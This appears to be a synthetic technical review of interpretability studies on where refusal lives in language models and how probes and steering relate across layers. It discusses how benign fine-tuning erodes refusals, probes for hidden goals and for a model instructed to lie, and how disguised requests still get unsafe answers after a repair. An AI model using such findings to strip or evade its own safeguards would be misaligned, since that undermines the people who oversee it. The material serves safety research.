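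These probes use six layers spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the network's depth, rather than a single best layer. The best probe combines information across layers and tokens. A simpler version trains a linear probe at each of the six depths and averages the probes with a training loss below 0.6. This threshold is lenient, since random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Because the scores combine layers, they don't show how well each depth would detect a hidden goal on its own.

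## What fine-tuning changes, layer by layer

Another way to locate refusal is to compare a model before and after training that changes how often it refuses. Even fine-tuning on harmless data, such as solved mathematics problems, can have this effect. If the model's activations for harmful requests change mainly at certain layers, refusal may depend on those layers.

Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two layers. The fine-tuned version starts from the other's weights, so a given coordinate usually keeps much the same role, and researchers can subtract one activation from the other directly. The difficulty is that changes accumulate. Write $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention and MLP steps of layer $k$ add to the residual stream, and $\Delta$ for the difference between the versions. If fine-tuning leaves the embeddings alone,

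$$\Delta h_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\right).$$

If fine-tuning changes the activations at layer 20, the cause may lie in any of the first twenty layers. What layer 20 adds can change even if its weights don't, because its input is also different. Late layers tend to change most, regardless of what the model has learned.

### The CKA distance ratio

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) correct for this general growth by comparing two kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. After fine-tuning, the smaller model fulfilled 20% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10%, and the larger model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

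At each layer, they computed the CKA between the original and the fine-tuned activations at the final prompt token, once for the 300 harmful requests and once for 300 ordinary instructions. One minus CKA measures how much the arrangement of the prompts changed. The CKA distance ratio divides the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_\ell^{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_\ell^{\text{harmless}}}.$$

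At layer 23 of the smaller model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. The corresponding distances (1 − CKA) are 0.181 and 0.080, a ratio of about 2.3. The last layer changed much more, but about equally for both kinds of prompt, with distances of 0.541 and 0.528 and a ratio of 1.02.

The ratio peaks at layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the smaller model, where it ranges from 1.45 to 2.27, and at layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the larger model, where it ranges from 1.25 to 1.50. Both peaks fall between about 54% and 72% of the way through the layers.

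The peaks are less distinct than this suggests. In the smaller model, the ratio exceeds 1 at every layer from 2 to 11 and reaches 2.21 at layer 6. Zhu and colleagues dismiss these values as noise because the distances are tiny. At layer 6 they are 0.024 and 0.011, and if the second were 0.016, the ratio would drop to 1.5. That is a fair reason to distrust any single value, but ten consecutive ratios above 1 could also be a small real effect. In the larger model, four layers between 5 and 10 have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, higher than the 1.25 at layer 19, which counts as part of the peak.

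### What bias does to the ratio

Zhu and colleagues give the ordinary formula for linear CKA and mention no debiasing. Without it, 300 prompts would give unrelated activations spread across all dimensions a score of 0.87 in the smaller model (2,048 dimensions) and 0.92 in the larger one (3,584). The measured scores fall to 0.46 and 0.58 in the late layers, so the real activations there must occupy far fewer directions, and the bias is smaller than in this worst case.

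Some of it would cancel in a ratio, but only if both sets of prompts spread over equally many directions. In a simple case, where the variance is equal along $p$ directions and fine-tuning adds random noise, ordinary CKA shrinks a true distance $D$ to roughly

$$\frac{D}{1+p/n}$$

for $n$ prompts. Suppose the harmful requests spread over 50 directions and the more varied ordinary instructions over 200. With 300 prompts of each kind, the first distance shrinks by a factor of 1.17 and the second by 1.67. The ratio would come out at 1.43 even if fine-tuning had changed both sets equally.

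That is as high as most of the peak in the larger model. The smaller model's 2.27 is harder to explain this way, since the ordinary instructions would have to fill about 500 directions. Bias would also have to vary with depth to produce a peak, which is possible but unproven. Recomputing both profiles with the debiased estimator would be an easy check, since it needs no new data.

### A refusal probe that falls to its baseline

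Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes at every layer. The first distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and its accuracy was about 98% both before and after fine-tuning. The second predicts whether the model will refuse a harmful request. After fine-tuning, its accuracy dropped at every layer to that of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

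The claim about recognition is plausible. The fine-tuned models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and 67% of the reasoning that led to harmful answers mentions safety or ethics. (The 98% itself may partly reflect differences in style, because the two classes come from different collections.)

The collapse of the second probe is less convincing. The original 3-billion-parameter model refused about 91% of the harmful requests, leaving only 26 that it did not refuse. The probe first beat its baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts.

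A probe's accuracy can also fail to show information that a layer still contains. After fine-tuning, this model began a chain of thought for 46% of the harmful requests. It fulfilled 42% of those and only 2% of the others, so beginning a chain of thought is a strong sign that the model will comply. The activations at the final prompt token must encode that choice, because the model computes the first token of its response there. But a probe that detected only this choice, even perfectly, would be most accurate if it always predicted "refuse", because the model refused most requests in both groups. Its accuracy would equal the baseline, while its AUROC would be about 0.81.

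What the model writes in its reasoning may then determine whether it complies, as seems to happen in the DeepSeek model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. A probe at the end of the prompt would miss that.

### Movement along a safety direction

To use the peaks for protection, Zhu and colleagues needed to find the direction in which the activations should not move. They gave the original model 520 harmful requests, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. For each layer, they took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token and scaled it to unit length to get the safety direction, $\hat S_\ell$. Both sets contain the same requests, so the direction cannot simply reflect how harmful the requests are. But every refusal uses the same fixed text, so the direction may partly reflect that wording.

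They found a second direction by subtracting the average activation for incorrect solutions from that for correct ones. They compared the two with a whitened cosine,

$$\cos_w(\hat R,\hat S) = \frac{\hat R^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat S}{\sqrt{(\hat R^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat R)(\hat S^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat S)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations plus a small constant on its diagonal. It averages about −0.13 within the peak layers of both models. Zhu and colleagues read the negative sign as a conflict, in which learning to reason well pushes activations away from refusal.

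That reading is doubtful for two reasons. The correct solutions are reference answers, whereas the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction may reflect who wrote a solution rather than whether it is correct. Also, the covariance matrix comes from only 600 prompts, which can vary along at most 599 directions. Its inverse gives the most weight to the other 1,449 or more directions, along which those prompts do not vary at all.

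The displacement of a prompt at layer $\ell$ is how far fine-tuning moved its activation along the safety direction:

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}})\cdot \hat S_\ell.$$

Negative displacement means movement away from refusal. In the larger model, displacement averaged −7.08 over the peak layers and was negative in all of them. In the smaller model, the layers moved in different directions and the average was almost zero (−0.013), although refusals had also fallen in that model.

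Among the prompts whose answers changed in harmfulness, displacement correlated with that change at 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that prompts pushed further from refusal got more harmful answers. But if an increase in harmfulness counts as positive, movement away from refusal should give a negative correlation. The positive correlations fit their interpretation only if they subtracted the harmfulness scores in the opposite order, and the paper does not specify the order.

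### The safety-direction penalty

The protection adds one term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^{\,2}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the training text, $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, so they can switch off the added weights to get the original activations for the same text. If a layer's activation moves by 3 along the safety direction and by 10 at right angles to it, the penalty counts only the 3, which leaves the model free to change in other directions.

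The table gives the results for different choices of $M$. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | original model | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| 3B | none | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B | original model | 13.3% | 79.5% |
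| 7B | none | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

In the larger model, penalising the five peak layers was enough, and it also removed nearly all the displacement in the unpenalised layers 20 to 24. In the smaller model, the penalty flattened the displacement at layers 20 to 26, but from layer 27 onwards the displacement stayed about as large as without a penalty (−3.0 versus −2.8), and most of the harm remained. Penalising only layers 20 and 21 made the next five layers move 2.8 times as far as without a penalty, which Zhu and colleagues call compensation. When they extended the penalty to all the neighbouring layers whose ratio was clearly above 1, the rate of harmful answers returned to its original level.

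If ratios above 1 identify the right layers to penalize, extending the penalty beyond those layers should make the results worse. In the larger model, extending it to layer 23, where the ratio is 0.74, raised the share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%.

Each row comes from a single training run, however, and the runs seem to vary a lot. With the penalty on layers 19 to 32 of the smaller model, a strength of 0.05 gave 10.3% harmful answers, 0.1 gave 18.0% and 0.5 gave 10.0%. Nothing about the method explains why 0.1 should work so much worse than both 0.05 and 0.5. If chance can move the result by almost 8 points, it could also account for the 8-point difference between layers 15–19 and 15–23. Every set of layers that Zhu and colleagues penalised included part of the peak, so the results cannot show that a penalty on, say, layers 5 to 9 would have failed.

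The smaller model's safety seems to have recovered less than its 10% rate of harmful answers suggests. Of its 270 answers that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful content. The grader saw only the text outside the reasoning, which may be why it passed them. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the rate to 29%. The penalty made the larger model safer in a different way, by partly stopping it from applying its new habit of reasoning to harmful requests. It began a chain of thought for 18% of them instead of 60%.

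The loss of refusals does not occur in every model either. Of the five models Zhu and colleagues tested, only these two lost refusals while keeping their scores on reasoning tests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 became slightly safer in both its training runs, and so did a Gemma and a Ministral model, though the last two got worse at mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model almost never wrote out its reasoning on harmful requests, which fits the idea that the harm comes through the chain of thought.

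### Transplanting weights

Transplanting weights can show which ones caused a change, which activations alone cannot do. In the transplants by Zong and colleagues, the MLP weights of layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, but by small margins.

The searches cover two pairs of models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and three sets of 30 harmful prompts. Each search began with the block that did best on its own. The table shows how many prompts the model refused after receiving a single block.

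| Pair | Prompts | Layers 8–11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

Layers 8 to 11 never won by more than one prompt. In the two ties, Zong and colleagues chose the block that produced more safe answers that weren't refusals. Coming first six times is still some evidence for these layers, but with 30 prompts, another block could easily have come first in any one search.

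In a repeat of the test with 100 prompts on the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals (13), followed by layers 20 to 23 (11). Copying the whole second half of the network, attention included, produced 44 refusals, while copying the first half produced only 24, even though it contains layers 8 to 11. The order was reversed in the Llama pair, where the first half produced 18 of 30 TwinPrompt refusals and the second half produced none.

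The blocks also interact strongly. On the 100 prompts, layers 16 to 19 alone produced at most 7 refusals, but adding them to layers 8 to 11 raised the total from 13 to 29, well above the sum of the two. Other layers interfere with each other. In the Qwen pair, layer 8 alone produced 6 refusals on AdvBench and layer 9 alone produced 5, but together they produced 2. A block's score alone therefore poorly predicts its effect in the complete safety-trained model, where every other layer has also changed.

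The Qwen model also refused more harmless prompts when more weights were in place. With all the MLP weights, it refused 61 of the 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. With only those from layers 8 to 11, it refused one harmless prompt.

### Patching the final layer

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate the change much later in the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 10,000 examples, after which it answered none of their harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, it answered about 60% of them.

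They then compared the two versions by activation patching. For each harmful prompt, they took the highest score that the model gives to any word that typically starts a refusal, and subtracted the highest score for any word that starts a compliant answer. Call the average of this margin $q_{\text{safe}}$ in the safe version and $q_{\text{tuned}}$ in the fine-tuned one. They copied the activation at layer $\ell$ from the safe version (the donor) into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. If the average margin is then $q_\ell$, the effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closed:

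$$E_\ell = \frac{q_\ell - q_{\text{tuned}}}{q_{\text{safe}} - q_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

The effect grew with depth, and the patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

But a patch at the final layer has to work almost completely, wherever the cause lies. The scores for the next word depend only on the last activation $h_L$ at that position:

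$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L),$$

where $W_U$ converts the activation into one score per word. Copying in the donor's $h_L$ gives the donor's scores exactly, unless fine-tuning has changed $W_U$ or the rescaling step before it. Those small differences are presumably where the missing 3.1% went. Suppose fine-tuning had altered only the weights of layer 3. The donor's final activation would still contain everything that followed from the original layer 3, and patching it would restore 100%.

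For the same reason, it is normal for the effect to grow with the depth of the patch. After a patch at layer 10, the later layers of the fine-tuned model still process the donor's activation and can draw information from the other tokens, which remain unpatched. A sudden jump in the curve between two layers would be more informative than its height at the last layer. It would be better still to replace only what the final layer adds to the residual stream and leave its input unchanged.

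Guo and colleagues have other evidence for a late change, which does not depend on patching. For each weight matrix, they measured how steeply the probability of a refusal varies with the weights. With $g_i$ the gradient of the log-probability of the desired refusal to prompt $i$, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

$$\hat F = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top.$$

After fine-tuning, sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in an MLP matrix of the last layer. For science questions, the same matrix became only 1.2 times as sharp. So the change in the last layers seems specific to refusal.

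It is less clear whether this causes the failures, because losing refusals can itself raise sharpness. If the model gives a word the probability $p$, the gradient of $\ln p$ with respect to that word's score is $1-p$. For a refusal word, this gradient is nearly zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls. This may explain part of the rise in sharpness near the output, but it cannot explain the fall in the middle layers.

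The information needed for refusal survives fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose more. When Guo and colleagues started the model's answer with "I'm sorry", the share of harmful answers fell from about 60% to 2%, with no change to the weights. Ten safety examples were enough to bring that share back to zero.

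### Scaling one layer at a time

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* locates refusal by changing the strength of a single layer. The method multiplies all the attention and MLP weights of layer $\ell$ by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, and counts refusals of harmless but alarming requests each time. With counts $c_\ell^+$ and $c_\ell^-$, the layer's sensitivity is

$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^+(\alpha)-c_\ell^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

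A layer's sensitivity is 200 if strengthening it by 10% leads to 20 more refusals than weakening it by 10%. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 18 falls inside the peak that Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. This is mildly encouraging, although a layer picked at random from those tested would fall inside the peak almost 30% of the time. The search began at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers contain no information about safety, so it could hardly have found the block that did best in the weight transplants.

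*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to every layer of Llama 3.1 and considered the sign of each score. Layer 13 again had the highest score, +200. Layer 12 had the lowest, −185, so strengthening it made the model refuse less. Layers 8 and 10 also had opposite effects (−170 and +180). Reporting a range such as "layers 8 to 13" would hide that some layers in it promote refusal and others suppress it.

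They also compared their ranking with those from three other methods on the same model. One method measures how far each layer's weights must be perturbed to counter harmful training, another uses the size of gradients on harmful data, and the third tracks changes in attention. Their top ten layers shared 4, 4 and 2 layers, respectively, with the top ten from scaling. Two random sets of ten out of 32 layers share 3.1 on average, so the overlap with scaling is about what chance would produce.

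### Change and causal importance

Methods that measure change might be expected to disagree with methods that measure influence. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary language tasks in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task.

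To measure change, they compared the attention patterns of each layer before and after fine-tuning, along with the layer's activations. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection from one component $u$ to a later one $v$. They removed the key information from an input, for example by masking the words that reveal a review's sentiment, and recorded the resulting change $\Delta a_v$ in what $v$ receives. The score is

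$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb E\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal L\cdot \Delta a_v\right]\right|,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. If the input to $v$ changes by 0.2 and each unit of change is worth 3 in $\mathcal L$, the connection scores 0.6. This is only a linear estimate, so they also patched the top connections for real, and performance fell much more than with random ones.

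The important components clustered in a few layers, and these were generally not the layers whose activations changed most. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the network in every model and task, as expected if differences accumulate in the residual stream. None of the tasks involved refusal, and three of the four models have at most about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for refusal or for larger models. It does show that a large change in a layer is weak evidence of the layer's importance, even when fine-tuning successfully teaches a task.

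Fine-tuning on one task damaged another more when both relied on the same components, and freezing those components prevented part of the damage. If refusal and mathematics also share components, the ones to protect would be those that refusal depends on, regardless of how much fine-tuning changes them.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies safety neurons, which are consistently crucial for handling harmful requests. They make up less than 1% of the parameters, belong mostly to attention rather than to the MLPs, and act together in the first several layers. This seems to contradict the weight transplants, where MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 worked best. Both results could be right if early attention collects the information that a request is harmful and later MLPs use it. Damaging the early attention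 would then stop refusals, but transplanting it alone would not create them.

### Protections that held up

One way to test whether refusal depends on certain layers is to protect them during fine-tuning and see whether this preserves refusal better than protecting other layers. The evidence that freezing the safety layers preserves refusal does not include this comparison, and neither does the evidence for the penalty on the safety direction.

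Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the whole network helps at first. In the safety-trained Llama model of Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning led to harmful answers for 60% of requests after 100 examples and 68% after 5,000. With LoRA, the figures were 11% and 31%. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method that favours weights where small changes have little effect, gave 42% and 49%. LoRA did better in Qwen2.5-7B, but its protection also weakened there with more data. Without the extra safety training, the Llama model with LoRA rose from 2% to 45%.

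Filtering the training data had a smaller effect. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* uses the sensitive layer to compare each training example with refusals and with harmful answers, then discards the 2,000 of 10,000 examples that most resemble the harmful answers. Across three models and three kinds of training data, this reduced the rate of the most harmful answers by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with discarding examples at random. The models learned their new tasks about as well as before. In Llama 3, rankings from the sensitive layer identified damaging examples better than rankings from any other layer between 11 and 31.

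Repair after fine-tuning worked best. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has slipped harmful examples into the training data. They then train a small LoRA adapter on only two layers, the ones with the highest and lowest sensitivity, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. A check on the activations switches the adapter on only when a request looks harmful. In Llama 3.1, unsafe answers fell from 11.4% to zero on prompts like those used for the repair, and to 1–2% on three other sets. The repair did little against disguised requests, with the model still giving unsafe answers to between 16% and 62% of them, depending on the disguise.

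Unlike the others, this study also compares repairing the selected layers with repairing different ones. In a Mistral model, harmful training examples had raised the share of unsafe answers to 49.4%. Repairing the two selected layers lowered it to 0.1%, and repairing other layers lowered it to 0.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the share had reached only 3.2%, the figures were 0.2% and 0.9%. Repairing the selected layers worked slightly better in both models, but repairing almost any layers would have been enough.

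## Layers that can be read and layers that can be steered

Researchers who want to steer a model often train a probe at every layer and then intervene where the probe works best. They assume that the model uses the information at the layer where it is easiest to read. In 2026, several studies measured reading and steering in the same models, and the best layer for reading often differed from the best layer for steering.

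### A feature that no later layer reads

A small constructed case shows how the assumption can fail. Let $f$ be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Layer 4 of a 32-layer model writes a noisy copy of $f$, called $a$, along one direction of the residual stream. Layer 10 reads $a$, adds the influence of other things such as the system prompt, and writes the result $b$ along another direction:

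$$a = f + n, \qquad b = a + e.$$

The noise $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other influences $e$ have a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses if $b$ is positive, and no layer after the tenth reads $a$.

Nothing erases $a$, so it stays in the stream to the end, and a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 0.998 at every layer from 4 to 32. Changing $a$ before layer 10 can change the answer, but changing it later has no effect on it. If layer 20 removed some of the noise in $a$, the probe would work best there, ten layers after changes to $a$ stop affecting the answer.

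Something similar happens in a trained network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets. At a closing bracket, probes can read the nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket is the most recent one still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, while blocking the attention link to the most recent open bracket destroyed it. These interventions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model evidently did not need the depth and distance information that probes could read.

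A change to the activations can also disappear before it reaches the output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At layer 0, a linear probe explained 95% of the variance in how much of the task remained. The researchers shifted the activations there until the probe's estimate of progress rose by 20 percentage points. Probes at the later layers still gave the old estimate, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of a later stage.

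The conclusion that progress is not steerable is based on interventions at layer 0 only, using the smallest shift that would produce the desired probe reading. A larger shift or a later layer might have worked. The probe also seems to have relied on the images alone, since its reading hardly changed when the instruction named a different object.

*Stories in Space* (2026) steered along a probe's weights near layer 9, where the probes performed close to their best, but the effect faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Steering at a single layer was part of the problem, since steering over a range of layers did change the output.

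### Steering emotion in three models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the two kinds of layer in three models that accept text, audio and images. The task was to make the models' writing more joyful, angry or sad. At each layer, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for emotional and neutral inputs, removed the two directions along which all the activations vary most, and scaled the result to length one. They then added this direction $v_\ell$ during generation:

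$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + 0.12\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\, v_\ell.$$

A separate classifier estimated the probability that each text expressed the target emotion. The steering score is the average increase in that probability over unsteered text. Random directions of the same size served as a control.

| Model | Best probe layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation across layers |
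|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best probe layers are scattered over most of the network, while the best steering layers all lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the network's depth. Wang and colleagues call this band an architectural invariant, which is too strong a claim for three models. If each model's best steering layer were equally likely to be at any depth, all three would fall within a band this narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM also barely responded to steering. Even intervening at four layers at once raised its probability of joy by only 0.02, with an interval that included zero, so the location of its best steering layer may mostly reflect noise.

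For Qwen, the paper reports a 26-fold gap between good and bad steering layers, but this compares four layers with one. Steering four layers together raised the probability of joy by 0.55, and steering layer 27 alone raised it by 0.02. Comparing single layers is fairer. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect of layer 27, though the interval just included zero. In a larger sweep, steering layer 18 raised it by 0.19 and steering the last three layers had almost no effect, so the middle layers probably do work better.

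In Qwen, the layers that work well for probing and for steering differ less than the peak of the probe curve suggests. The curve shows how well probes trained on audio or images recognise emotion in text. It had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, where steering worked best, so a researcher who chose the earliest layer with nearly the highest accuracy would have found a good layer for steering.

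Why would steering fail at a layer that is so easy to read? The researchers used the logit lens to see when the word for the target emotion became a likely next word. In Qwen, it typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, so a change at layer 27 may come too late to alter the choice. They propose that steering needs both readable information and enough remaining layers to act on it:

$$\text{effect}_\ell \;\propto\; \max(0,\,\text{accuracy}_\ell-\theta)\cdot\max(0,\,\ell_{\max}-\ell-\tau).$$

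Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer, $\theta$ is the accuracy below which steering has no effect, and $\tau$ is the number of remaining layers that steering needs. The formula gives the right layer for Qwen but is off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately to each model, so they had two adjustable numbers for each layer they predicted. The close results for Qwen and Phi-4 are therefore weak evidence for the formula.

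### Small gains in speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* that the relation between reading and steering varies a lot between cases. They studied speech recognisers that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. For each comparison, they moved the activations of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer, and measured the benefit as the reduction in wrongly transcribed words.

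For the speaker's sex in the Whisper model, the probe worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. For age in the HuBERT model, the best layers were 13 and 12, and the correlation was 0.64. (Steering Whisper along the probe's own weights gave a correlation of −0.29, which chance could easily produce.)

The size of the possible gain may explain much of this difference. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.8 percentage points, and the improvements that held up in reruns were below 0.25 points, so ranking 24 layers by these effects mostly reflects noise. HuBERT's error rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points, which left more room for steering to show a pattern. Word errors are also an indirect measure of whether a recogniser uses information about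 a speaker's sex, because it could use that information without making more mistakes.

A probe cannot confirm that steering has worked. In the Wav2Vec2 model, for example, one intervention raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as women's from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without steering, and transcription had become slightly worse. This intervention would have passed the test by Ermellino and colleagues, which fed altered activations back to the same probe.

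### A nearly flat probe curve

Even for reading a concept, it may not matter much which layer has the best probe. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) trained probes at ten depths in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The probes detected whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether a model could answer a question correctly. For each model and concept, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upward. Sadeghi and Becker had chosen a layer at about 0.44 of the depth in advance, and its confidence interval overlapped that of the best layer in all nine cases.

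Steering varied much more. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words as the next word. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, steered along the difference-in-means direction.

| Relative depth | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
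|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.31 | 0.957 | 0.23 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.19 | 0.977 | 1.11 |
| 0.63 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

A probe for truthfulness works equally well at depths 0.31 and 0.63, but steering is about seven times as strong at 0.31. Sentiment steering is still at full strength near the end of the network. These results conflict with the idea that one band of layers suits every concept.

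The studies may conflict partly because they scored steering differently. Steering a late layer can directly raise the probability of "great" as the next word, which is all the sentiment test required, while the emotion study judged whole passages. The sweep also pushed each model by the same relative amount at every depth, so the side effects differed between layers.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

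The main question for Sadeghi and Becker was whether the same direction is best for both purposes at a given layer. They compared a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects strongly for the spread within each class, much as linear discriminant analysis does. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the plain difference in means. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

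Different directions worked best for reading and steering. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the difference in means. This gain shrank or vanished when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

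In 59 of 60 cases, covering ten depths, three models and the two concepts, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe directions were. This criterion is lenient because it allows the two ranges to overlap, but they overlapped in only five cases.

The constructed model with $a$ and $b$ shows how this can happen. After layer 10, the best linear probe for harm gives $b$ a weight of zero, because $b$ is $a$ plus something unrelated to harm. Steering along that probe leaves $b$ unchanged, so it has no effect. The class averages differ equally in $a$ and $b$, so steering along the difference in means moves $b$ and can change the answer. The difference in means is a worse detector than the probe because it includes the noise in $b$.

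An intervention at a probe's best layer may therefore fail because of the steering direction rather than the layer. The robot study and *Stories in Space* both steered along probe weights, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Features behind a lying probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe into components to test which ones affect a model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B and the setup of Long and colleagues, in which a prompt tells the model to assess statements incorrectly. The probe reads layer 20 and separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even under that prompt.

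If a sparse autoencoder's features have strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i),$$

so $|w^\top d_i|$ measures how heavily the probe weights feature $i$. To rank the same features by their influence on the output, the researchers calculated how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with each $f_i$.

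The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. Chance would give fewer than one shared feature in a dictionary of 16,384, so the overlap is real but small.

They then removed sets of features from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

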